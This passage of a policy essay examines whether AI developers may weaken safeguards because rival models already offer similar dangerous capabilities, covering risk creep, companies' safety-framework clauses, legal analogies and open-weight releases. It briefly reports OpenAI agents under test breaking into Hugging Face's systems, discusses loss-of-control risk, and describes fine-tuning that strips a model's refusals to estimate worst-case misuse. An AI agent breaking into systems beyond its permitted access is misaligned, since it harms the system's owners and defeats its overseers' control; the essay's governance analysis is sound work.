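The better argument for a moving baseline is that a safeguard's effect depends on which other models people can already use. If anyone can download a model that raises the volunteers' success rate to 24%, making the new model refuse these tasks lowers their success rate by only one point, even though the risk is high. This assumes that they know about the other model and can easily switch to it. But a developer that reports only the one-point difference leaves out the rise in risk of more than 20 points since 2023, which is what the public most needs to know.

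### How small steps add up

Suppose a rule allows each new model to be up to 5% riskier than the riskiest model then available, and each developer uses the full 5%. After n releases, the riskiest model is 1.05ⁿ times as risky as the riskiest one at the start.

| Releases | Increase over the previous riskiest model | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
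| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 5% | 108% |
| 30 | 5% | 332% |

Risk doubles after about 15 releases (1.05¹⁵ = 2.08), but a reviewer who compares each release only with the previous one sees a 5% increase every time. If they approved the first release, they have no new reason to object to the fifteenth. A reviewer who uses a fixed baseline sees the figures in the last column.

If six developers each released three models a year, fifteen releases would take ten months. The doubling would happen that fast only if every release set a new high, which is unrealistic because many new models are small or cheap versions of existing ones. If one release in three set a new high, the doubling would take two and a half years.

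It also matters whether the rule allows 5% or 5 percentage points. If each release could raise the risk by 5% of its current level, 15 releases would take a yearly risk of 0.1% to about 0.2%, and a yearly risk of 10% to about 21%. The second increase is a hundred times as large. A limit in percentage points stops the allowance from growing with the risk, though small additions still accumulate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that criminals cause a certain amount of damage.

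The Frontier Model Forum calls this accumulation "risk creep" and acknowledges that marginal assessments may allow it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI with mature safety-critical industries, most of which judge a system's risk against a stable baseline. AI developers use different baselines, some of which shift as competitors release new models, so absolute risk could rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

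A rule could combine the two kinds of baseline. A regulator might allow each release to increase risk by up to 5% over the previous one, but cap total risk at 25% above the 2023 level. Four releases that each added the full 5% would raise risk by about 22%, and a fifth would exceed the cap. Developers could still make small changes without much argument, but at the cap someone would have to decide openly whether to accept more risk.

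### What six developers wrote

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Developer | What it compared its model with | Possible effect of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A developer at or near a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required |
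| OpenAI | A developer whose system had "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could adjust its safeguards in that area, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security | Google DeepMind might adjust its recommended security level |
| Meta | What would happen without "this particular model" | The model might not reach Meta's "critical" threshold |
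| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including open-weight models | Microsoft might assign the model a lower capability level |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, "such as internet search" | The model might not reach Amazon's threshold |

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote exceptions that let them argue for weaker safeguards after a model crossed a threshold and safeguards became due. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon included the comparison with a baseline in the assessment itself, so a model that added little risk might never cross the threshold. The second approach favours developers more, because they never have to announce that they are departing from their normal rules.

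Meta's version goes furthest. Its thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios, and a model was critical only if the scenario would not occur without it. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, either of which would let a terrorist group make a weapon. The group could use either one, so neither model uniquely enables the attack, and neither is critical under Meta's definition. The same difficulty arises if a court reads "materially contribute" in SB 53 to mean that the harm would not have happened otherwise.

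The Frontier Model Forum describes Meta as asking whether a model makes possible an outcome that people could not *previously* achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. Read that way, the test might solve the problem, because the company that released first couldn't cite a later model. But Meta's own definition, as Williams and colleagues quote it, doesn't limit the comparison to earlier tools, and they find it unclear how Meta applies the test.

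Amazon's clause illustrates the ambiguity that Alaga and Chen describe. If "existing tools" means search engines and similar technology, Amazon was using something close to a pre-AI baseline. If it includes chatbots, the baseline rises with every release by a competitor. Microsoft removed this ambiguity by naming open-weight models and adding the word "currently", so its baseline moves over time.

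Google DeepMind changed its framework's wording during 2025. The June version allowed weaker security if a model was no more capable than widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version dropped the condition about severe risks and required only that comparable public models have weaker security. The company also removed a statement that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, though it still described its security recommendations as "of limited social utility" unless the whole field followed them.

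Google DeepMind's clause covers security, meaning protection of the weights against theft. The comparison is most persuasive here, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. Williams and colleagues say the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models appears to allow comparisons with open models for security, but they find it less clear whether it allows comparisons with competitors when a company chooses safeguards against misuse.

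The wording for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon is as of October 2025. These documents change often (Google DeepMind's was already in its third version), so a company or regulator should check the current text before relying on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced larger changes since then.

### Anthropic since version 3.0

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, mentioned competitors only in connection with an "extreme emergency". If a reckless developer seemed about to cause a catastrophe, and AI would help to prevent it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting government authorities. In October 2024 the company widened this exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and whose actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its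 own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to act. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it also promised to keep "more conservative safeguards than the other AI developer".

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026), which took effect on July 8, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The policy argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what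 Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says Anthropic can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

The new policy uses both kinds of baseline. A model crosses the policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if it lets a well-funded team do what would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". Under that baseline, a rival's 2026 model has no effect on whether Anthropic's model crosses the threshold.

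Competitors matter when the company decides whether to go ahead. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the absolute risk left after its safeguards. It must also say when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to what others already pose. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk industry-wide, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it has to explain:

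- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits there are in continuing
- what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve them.

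The policy defines marginal risk narrowly in one respect, because a marginal-risk argument has to rest on risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic could withdraw its own older models, so the risks they pose are hardly unavoidable, and the company would struggle to cite them as it did for Fable 5.

This is stricter than the 2025 clause on disclosure and approval, but looser on safeguards. Anthropic no longer makes a general promise to stay more careful than the developer it compares itself with, and it sets no limit on how much risk a marginal argument can justify. A reader of the Risk Report should be able to see that the company relied on such an argument, but the decision might not have violated anything in the policy.

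Under the policy, competitors' behaviour can also raise the standard Anthropic commits to, mostly for models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it commits to delaying development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding their overall level of protection, again delaying if necessary. Anthropic admits that in many situations it won't have enough information to know whether these conditions hold.

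None of this determines Anthropic's obligations under California law. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and it addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. Any clause that might weaken its duties under the statute would be in those documents.

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. It attached more conditions than any of the other five companies. It must:

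- rigorously confirm that another developer has released or developed such a system without comparable safeguards
- assess that adjusting its own safeguards doesn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's
- share information to support that claim

If every developer had to stay more protective than the one it cited, none could use the clause to go below the lowest existing standard. Standards would fall to just above those of the least careful company and stay there until that company, or another without such a clause, lowered them again.

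Keeping safeguards "just above" a rival's could still allow a large reduction. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could lower its own to 61% and remain the more protective of the two. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent that, and OpenAI itself judges what counts as meaningful. The comparison is also coarse, because it applies when the other system has reached "High" or "Critical" capability. A model near the top of the High range could in principle be compared with one that has barely entered it.

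As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the marginal-risk clause will survive OpenAI's rewrite of the framework. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that on August 18 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, after concluding that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI was still using the framework's capability levels on November 5, when it released a Critical-rated model to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

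### Has any company used its clause?

There is no clear evidence that any developer has used such a clause, but the clauses differ in how visible their use would be. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any adjustment, so the lack of a known announcement suggests that it hasn't adjusted anything. Its public decisions in 2026 also chose caution. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some reinforcement training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. OpenAI would have had less reason to wait if it were relying on its rivals' weaker safeguards.

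In the misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated. These are claims about absolute risk, but they concern only one kind of threat, and any decision made since August would appear in a later report. Anthropic's availability claim over Fable 5 doesn't count as a use of the policy's marginal-risk provisions.

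Google DeepMind attached no comparable promise of disclosure to the clause on security levels, so outsiders can infer very little from the absence of an announcement. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon apply the comparison whenever they assess a model, rather than through an exception, and the public may see only the conclusion that the model fell below a threshold. To learn how much rivals' models had influenced that conclusion, a regulator would have to ask for the assessment under both a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline.

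### Hip implants and trains

Regulators of other products have long compared new versions with old ones. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can clear many medical devices for sale if they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, usually without new clinical trials. The earlier device may have been cleared the same way, through comparison with a still older one. The Institute of Medicine's 2011 report *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* concluded that this process does not generally establish that a device is safe and effective. Many of the devices at the start of these chains of comparison were on sale before the modern rules began in 1976, and nobody had systematically assessed them. The institute recommended a new system, though it didn't claim that the devices already cleared were generally unsafe.

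Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, traced one such chain back through dozens of devices over more than five decades. It led to the DePuy ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant that its maker recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery. Some of the earlier devices had fallen out of use because of their own high failure rates, but they could still support the claim that a later device was equivalent.

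The same thing could happen with an inheritance claim. A developer could show that its model is close to the previous one, which was close to the one before, and so on back to a model that nobody tested properly. Even if each comparison is honest, the last model can still be dangerous. AI developers can often test a dangerous capability directly before release, whereas a hip implant may take years to fail. A comparison with an earlier model is therefore a poor reason to skip a test that the company could run in a week.

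European transport regulators avoid this problem with a baseline that moves only towards safety. Williams and colleagues explain that under the GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Unlike the AI companies' clauses, GAMAB has no allowance for a small increase in risk, and its standard is the state of the art instead of the least careful competitor. If each new system were 5% safer than the last, and regulators then held the next one to that level, risk would halve after about 14 systems.

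Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They say the argument sometimes works in pathogen research. If several laboratories already study a virus, regulators may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low, whereas work on a new pathogen would face more resistance. But those laboratories operate under strict oversight, so an authority has already examined and accepted the existing risk. When an AI developer uses a rival's poorly protected model as its baseline, usually no authority has examined and accepted that model's risk.

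## Why refuse the defence, and what can be said for it?

The arguments against the defence are strongest when a company uses it to escape a duty altogether. The arguments for it mostly support the smaller concession of letting a company do less work when someone else has already done part of it properly.

### Would attackers really use the other model?

The availability claim assumes that an attacker needs only one model that will help, and that a rival already offers one. If so, removing the safeguards from a second, equally capable model does not change the number of successful attacks. In their brief on competitors' models, Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this to be true and say how plausible each one is.

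| Condition | Their assessment | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the rival's model | Questionable | The model's dangerous capabilities may not be public knowledge |
| They can switch to it with little trouble | Questionable | It may need more computing power or technical skill, especially if they are moving from a closed model to an open one |
| Using both models gives them no extra help | Unlikely | Each model may be better at a different part of the task |

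Suppose 100 people want help with the same kind of attack. Only 70 have heard that a rival's open-weight model will provide it, and only 50 of those can get the model running. A well-known company then removes the refusals from its own chatbot, which is just as capable and which anyone can use. The number of people who can get this help rises from 50 to 100, even though the capability was "already available".

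A defender of the claim could say that the 50 who got the rival's model running are probably the more skilled and dangerous half. That is a fair point, and Williams and colleagues think switching costs are probably low in most cases. But skilled attackers are also the most able to combine two models, for example by planning an attack with one and writing the code with the other. The claim is therefore doubtful for both groups, because unskilled attackers may not find the other model or manage to use it, and skilled ones may gain from having both.

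A company could check some of this, for instance by asking volunteers without technical training to find and run the rival's model. According to Williams and colleagues, developers don't explain in their safety frameworks how they would establish that lowering safeguards leaves total risk unchanged.

### Accidents and loss of control

Comparing models in this way makes sense only if someone is choosing between them, and people don't choose accidental harm. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice or encourages a suicidal user, the harm depends on how many people talk to it. Those people are no safer because a rival chatbot gives bad advice to its own users. Total exposure could stay the same if a new chatbot only took users from an existing one, but a company would have to show that this had happened.

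Williams and colleagues consider the argument weaker still for loss of control, in which an AI system acts beyond its operators' ability to stop it. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second model with the same, independent risk would nearly double the total, to 1.99% (1 − 0.99²). Ten such models would have a combined risk of about 9.6%. The total could be higher if escaped models exchanged code or reinforced each other's behaviour.

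The combined risk could also be lower, because developers use similar methods and their models may share the same flaws. If ten models all fail in exactly the same circumstances, together they pose the same 1% risk as one. A company that fine-tunes a model could use this to support an inheritance claim, since its model probably shares many of the parent model's flaws. But it would also have to show that people use the two models in similar ways. A flaw that does little harm in a chatbot could do a lot of harm in an agent with access to a company's servers.

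Measuring only added risk can be most misleading when the total risk is highest. If five developers each run an independent 50% risk of causing the same catastrophe, the total risk from four of them is about 94%, and the fifth adds only 3 percentage points. By this calculation, each of the five could truthfully call its own contribution small.

### Who has the evidence, and who benefits?

A company that makes the availability claim needs to know what a rival's model can do and how well the rival's safeguards work. The company rarely has good evidence of either, and it saves money if it concludes that the rival is less careful. These are good reasons not to let the company be the final judge of its own claim.

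Developers struggle to assess even their own models. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a developer may have access only to published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare with its own. Some safeguards are secret, and others don't show in the model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks differ in how they define risk levels and how often they require evaluations. Two companies that both call a model "high risk" may therefore mean different things.

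The incentives don't favour testing either. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a company that investigates its product's dangers may produce evidence that injured people can later use against it in court. A company that relies on the inheritance claim has a further reason to avoid testing, because the results might show that its fine-tuning added something.

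This argument supports making the company prove its claim, with independent checks, but doesn't show that the claim should always fail, because some of these claims can be checked. Anyone with enough computing power can test a rival's open-weight model. Developers can also cooperate to test each other's models, as in the joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that Williams and colleagues cite. An inheritance claim about an open-weight model is even easier to check, since the company that modified the model already has a copy of the base model.

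### If the least careful developer sets the standard

If each developer may lower its safeguards to match a rival's, one careless company can weaken protection across the industry. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes this as a possible "contagion effect". It also notes that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If most developers lowered their safeguards, injured people would find it harder to argue that any one developer fell below the industry's usual standard.

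The risk creep described in the previous section can also lower standards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new models with earlier AI systems can make intolerable risks seem normal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly objects that Microsoft's assessment depends on how much risk other companies will tolerate. It gives Microsoft 10% on whether risk modelling supports its thresholds.

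A defender could reply that a company can match a careless rival in one area without the whole industry following. The company could also promise to remain more careful than the rival, as OpenAI has, but that promise wouldn't bind other companies. A legal minimum would solve most of the problem, because competition could weaken safeguards only down to that minimum. The objection is therefore much stronger against an exemption from all safeguards than against a limited reduction.

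### Splitting the work between two companies

If one company trains a base model and another improves its capabilities, the defence can leave neither with a duty.

Suppose a rule requires safeguards for any model that completes more than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, unless the capability already existed. One company trains a base model that completes 3% of the tasks with one attempt at each, and releases it without further testing. A second company fine-tunes the model until it completes 60%, then shows that the base model could already complete 65% with 200 attempts at each task. The first company says its model was below the threshold, and the second says the capability was already there. This could happen without any planning, but a business could also arrange it deliberately through two subsidiaries.

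The gap arises because the companies measure the base model differently. If success within 200 attempts counts as a capability when the second company makes its defence, it should also count when the first company releases the model, and the first company would then have owed the duty. If only single attempts count, the second company's defence fails. Regulators could close this gap by applying one definition of capability to both companies, however they divide the remaining duties.

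### What the asbestos cases add

Lawyers have long dealt with defendants who say that the harm would have happened without them. A person suing for negligence must normally prove but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. Under a strict but-for test, a developer could escape liability for a cyberattack by proving that the attacker would have succeeded with another model.

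The test produced a harsh result for British workers with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. Many of them had breathed in asbestos dust while working for several employers, and nobody could tell whose dust had caused the disease. The Court of Appeal held that such a worker could recover no damages even if every employer had broken its duty to protect him, so each employer in effect escaped liability because the others had been careless too.

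The House of Lords' *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002) reversed that result. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), anyone who wrongfully exposed a victim to enough asbestos to materially increase the risk of mesothelioma is now liable for the whole loss. The company in that case was liable even though it had added only 18% to the victim's exposure from the general environment, and so accounted for about 15% of her total exposure (18/118).

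California's courts also relaxed the test. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that a worker with asbestos-related cancer had to show that a company's product was a substantial factor in the risk of developing the disease. The worker didn't have to prove whose fibres had started it.

To adapt these cases to AI, Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would cause the disease. Each company can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. The difficulty in *Fairchild* was that nobody knew whose dust had caused the harm. The five-mine example is closer to the availability claim because it is clear that no single company made the difference. Some courts would still hold each company liable.

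The availability claim is weaker than the mine owners' argument in one respect. All five mines exposed the worker to dust, but if an attacker used only one developer's model, rival models played no part in the attack. Excusing that developer because rival models were available would be like excusing a getaway driver because other drivers were for hire.

It will often be unclear which model an attacker used, or how much it helped. Ramakrishnan argues that courts often relax the rules of proof when those rules would leave a whole group of injured people without a remedy, especially if the defendant was clearly negligent. His best-known example is the litigation over DES, a drug that many companies made. Courts allowed people to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. This approach might suit an attack in which several models could have given the same help, although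 rival AI models are much less alike than copies of the same drug.

A developer might instead blame the person who bypassed its safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that this defence should work only if the bypass was sophisticated, since a developer shouldn't benefit from weak safeguards. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts now tend to accept it only if the misuse was unforeseeable. According to Williams and colleagues, a company that introduces a safeguard and then weakens it because of a competitor would struggle to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, because it had already recognised the risk.

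Courts have kept the asbestos exceptions narrow. The Law Gazette's *Personal injury law* quotes one of the *Fairchild* judges saying that courts should relax the normal test only with "considerable restraint". Gordon Rees' *Lenient Asbestos Causation Standard Rejected in Toxic Tort Case* describes a Californian case in which the defendants successfully opposed the relaxed test because experts disagreed about whether the chemical could cause that type of cancer. A court could be similarly cautious if experts disagreed about whether a model had significantly helped an attacker.

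The analogy has a more basic limit, which is that the asbestos companies had already broken a duty and the courts were deciding who should pay for the harm. A developer that raises the defence often denies that it had a duty at all. The asbestos cases give good grounds for rejecting "it would have happened anyway" as a complete excuse, but they can't determine which precautions a developer must take. A regulator also doesn't need to prove causation before it requires a test, because testing is meant to find danger before anyone is hurt.

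### What can be said for the defence

Safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate users. If attackers can do just as well with another model, a rule that requires a safeguard has these drawbacks and no benefit. This is a good argument when the other model is beyond anyone's control, for example because thousands of people have already downloaded it.

The argument is much weaker when the regulator could require the rival to add the safeguard too. Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous closed models without safeguards. Each can correctly say that adding safeguards to its own model would achieve nothing while the other stays unprotected. If the regulator excuses both, attackers keep the access to both models that they would lose if it excused neither. The argument is also a weak objection to testing, which can warn the public and the government about a danger even when no single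 company can remove it.

A second argument for the defence is that it avoids duplicated work. Suppose 400 small firms fine-tune the same base model to process invoices, and a full evaluation for biological and cyber risks costs $250,000. If every firm had to pay for one, they would spend $100 million to learn almost the same thing 400 times. One full evaluation of the base model and a $5,000 check of each modified version would cost $2.25 million in total. These prices are invented, but a full evaluation could easily cost more than a small firm or a university research group can afford. The saving is legitimate only if someone has evaluated the base model and the firms can see the results.

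Careful developers may also lose customers to careless ones. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards can be expensive and slow, but add that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and prepare a company for future regulation. Those benefits may not cover the cost. But the risk of losing customers is mainly a reason to apply the same rules to everyone, because a duty that binds all competitors doesn't put the careful ones at a disadvantage. Competition is a stronger objection when the competitor is in a country whose government won't cooperate.

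Withholding a model that finds software vulnerabilities also takes a useful tool away from the people who defend computer systems, and it does little to hinder attackers who have something comparable. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's claim that one of its models found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Defenders lost such a tool in June 2026, when the Fable 5 order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5.

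This is a strong reason not to ban a model merely because it is dangerous, but the model still needs to be tested and access to it controlled. A developer can give defenders early access while keeping stronger safeguards for everyone else. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence law takes account of an activity's benefits to other people. A court applying negligence law can consider what defenders gain from a model without assuming that its developer owed no duty of care.

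Finally, holding a modifier responsible can seem unfair when the original developer created the danger and is usually better placed to deal with it. But responsibility can be shared. A Lawfare essay on treating AI as a product says that courts must consider whether a downstream company or user is also responsible. A firm that makes a capability much more reliable has contributed to the danger even if it didn't create the capability. Someone also has to deal with the danger if the original developer has gone out of business or is outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

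### Exemption and adjustment

Most of the good arguments for the defence support an adjustment to a company's duty rather than an exemption from it. Under an adjustment, a company that shows the capability already existed still has the duty, but may be able to meet it with a narrower assessment or a different safeguard.

Courts have made a similar distinction when several defendants contributed to a risk. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a worker had breathed in asbestos while working for six employers in turn, and nobody could prove whose dust had caused his disease. The trial judge ordered each employer to pay damages in proportion to the risk it had added, so an employer responsible for 10% of the total risk would pay 10% of the damages instead of everything or nothing.

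An adjustment could reduce the testing required of the invented security-testing firm. If the base model's developer had already tested the model thoroughly for biological risks, the firm might only need to check that fine-tuning hadn't changed those results. It would still need to test the model's hacking ability fully, because it trained the model to hack. It should also check whether its training had weakened the model's refusals. If the developer had never tested the base model, the firm's assessment would have to be broader.

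An adjustment can turn into an exemption if each company relies on the last company's reduced assessment. To prevent that, a regulator could require every reduced assessment to refer back to a full one, and set a date after which someone must repeat the full assessment. It could also require anyone who modifies a model to test whatever capability they were trying to improve. Under those rules, the 400 invoice firms would keep most of their savings, but no one could avoid testing just because an earlier model existed.

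### The chemicals that nobody tested

The United States has tried something close to an exemption for existing dangers. In 1976, Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which was supposed to protect the public from dangerous industrial chemicals. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market. Schmidt (2016) explains in *TSCA 2.0* that companies had to submit any health data they had when they introduced a new chemical, but nothing comparable pushed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the existing ones.

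The EPA could order companies to test an existing chemical only if it first showed that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk. It often lacked the data to show this, and companies didn't have to provide more. In *Chemical Regulation*, Stephenson (2006) told the Senate that the agency had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. He was testifying for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

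In 2013, GAO reported that a rule requiring chemical tests could take three to five years to finalise, and that companies then needed another two to two and a half years to do the tests. Since 2009, the EPA had required tests of just 34 chemicals.

It restricted even fewer. GAO's 2009 report *Chemical Regulation* counted only five existing chemicals that the EPA had regulated as unreasonable risks since 1976. In 1989 the agency tried to phase out most uses of asbestos, a known cause of cancer, but a federal court overturned most of the rule two years later. According to Schmidt, the court found that the EPA hadn't properly considered less burdensome options, such as warning labels.

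Leaving old chemicals on the market also made them look safe. Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, write that the law covered these chemicals but let companies go on selling them without an EPA review. Many people mistook this for approval, and manufacturers built complicated supply chains around chemicals that nobody had properly assessed. Something similar could happen if thousands of companies built products on an untested base model. Each new product would make the model harder to withdraw, and people might take its popularity as evidence that it was safe.

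Since Congress changed the law in 2016, the EPA can order companies to test existing chemicals without first showing that they may be dangerous. It must also sort the chemicals still in use into high and low priority, and give the high-priority ones a full risk evaluation. Schmidt also describes testing in stages, in which companies do basic tests first and more demanding ones only if the early results justify them. A chemical's age no longer keeps it from being reviewed, but the amount of work depends on the likely risk. This kind of adjustment would suit modified AI models well.

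In 2023, GAO warned that, despite the reform, the EPA would probably keep struggling to meet its deadlines unless it improved its workforce planning. Clearing a backlog of untested products is slow even when the law allows it, so it would be much easier to test base models before thousands of companies depend on them.

The comparison with AI is limited, because the 1976 law did little to make companies test *new* chemicals either. In 2005, GAO found that companies generally didn't test them voluntarily, and that the EPA often had to predict a new chemical's toxicity from similar molecules. The exemption for existing chemicals was therefore only one cause of the lack of data. The EPA also had to meet a heavy burden of proof before it could act, and removing the exemption wouldn't have changed that.

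The products also differ. An old chemical is the same substance whichever company sells it, while a fine-tuned model can behave quite differently from its base. Chemicals, like hip implants, can also take years to cause visible harm, while many AI capabilities are quick to test. Both differences weaken the case for excusing a modified model from testing. However, chemical regulators could at least study people who had lived with the old substances for years. AI regulators have only a short record of how people use and misuse the most capable models.

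The 1976 law also separated existing chemicals from new ones only once. A chemical that wasn't on the original list counted as new, even if many similar chemicals were already on sale. An availability exemption for AI would have no fixed list, because developers could use each dangerous model that reached the market as an excuse for the next one.

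## Can a developer release open weights because similar models are already public?

A developer has a reasonable case for publishing a model's weights if equally dangerous weights are already public and it has tested its own model after modifying it as an attacker would. The claim that a capability is already available is stronger when the rival model is open than when it is closed, because anyone can download an open model and its developer can't monitor its use or switch it off. A comparison with a downloadable model also holds for as long as people keep copies, unlike a comparison with Fable 5.

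That permanence also makes mistakes more serious. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that a developer can ask sharing sites to stop offering its weights, but it can't revoke the copies people already have, and they can pass those on to each other. A company that underestimates the risk of a closed model can tighten the filters or suspend access, but it has almost no way to correct the same mistake with an open model. An open release therefore calls for better evidence than a closed one, although developers seldom publish any.

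### A method from 2024

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for working out how much risk open models add for a particular kind of misuse. They applied the steps to two examples, including the use of AI to search for security flaws in software.

| Step | Their answer for software flaws, in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Attackers, from lone hackers to governments, could automate the search |
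| Existing risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools, and needed to find only one usable flaw |
| Existing defences | Defenders could run the same tools first, protect systems in layers and pay outsiders to report flaws |
| Evidence of added risk | They knew of no attackers who had succeeded in this with an open model |
| Ease of defending against new risk | Defenders could use language models too, and had better access to their own systems |
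| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders would keep their access to the best tools, and better models would not greatly favour attackers |

They concluded that the added risk was low, but reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of people made without their consent. People had long faked such images with editing software, but that took some skill. A non-expert could make them with an open image model that someone had adapted to depict a particular person, and there were already real victims.

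They also checked seven earlier studies of open models against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They wrote that these studies weren't necessarily wrong, but didn't show on their own that open models added risk.

The low rating for software flaws depended heavily on the assumptions in the last row, and AI models have since become much better at hacking. An analyst would have to redo the whole table today.

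The second step of this method is to assess how much risk there would be *without* open models. On that baseline, a developer defending a new open release can't count other open models as part of the existing risk. Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines, so the developer can compare its model with existing open models, but that comparison shows only whether one more open model changes the risk. They also say their method can't settle a release decision by itself, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

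### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI made the most detailed public comparison of this kind in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to estimate how dangerous skilled attackers could make the larger model. Until then, developers had mostly reported how often an open model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what the model would do once someone had trained it not to refuse.

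The team removed the model's refusals and then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. The team imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The comparison models were three open ones (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level at which its safety framework calls for strong safeguards.

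| Tests | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, by OpenAI | Slightly better on one test, worse on the others | Usually the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology, by the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access |
| Hacking, by OpenAI | Worse on every test | Not compared |

In biology, the modified model answered written questions well but was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Part of its improvement came from no longer refusing to answer.

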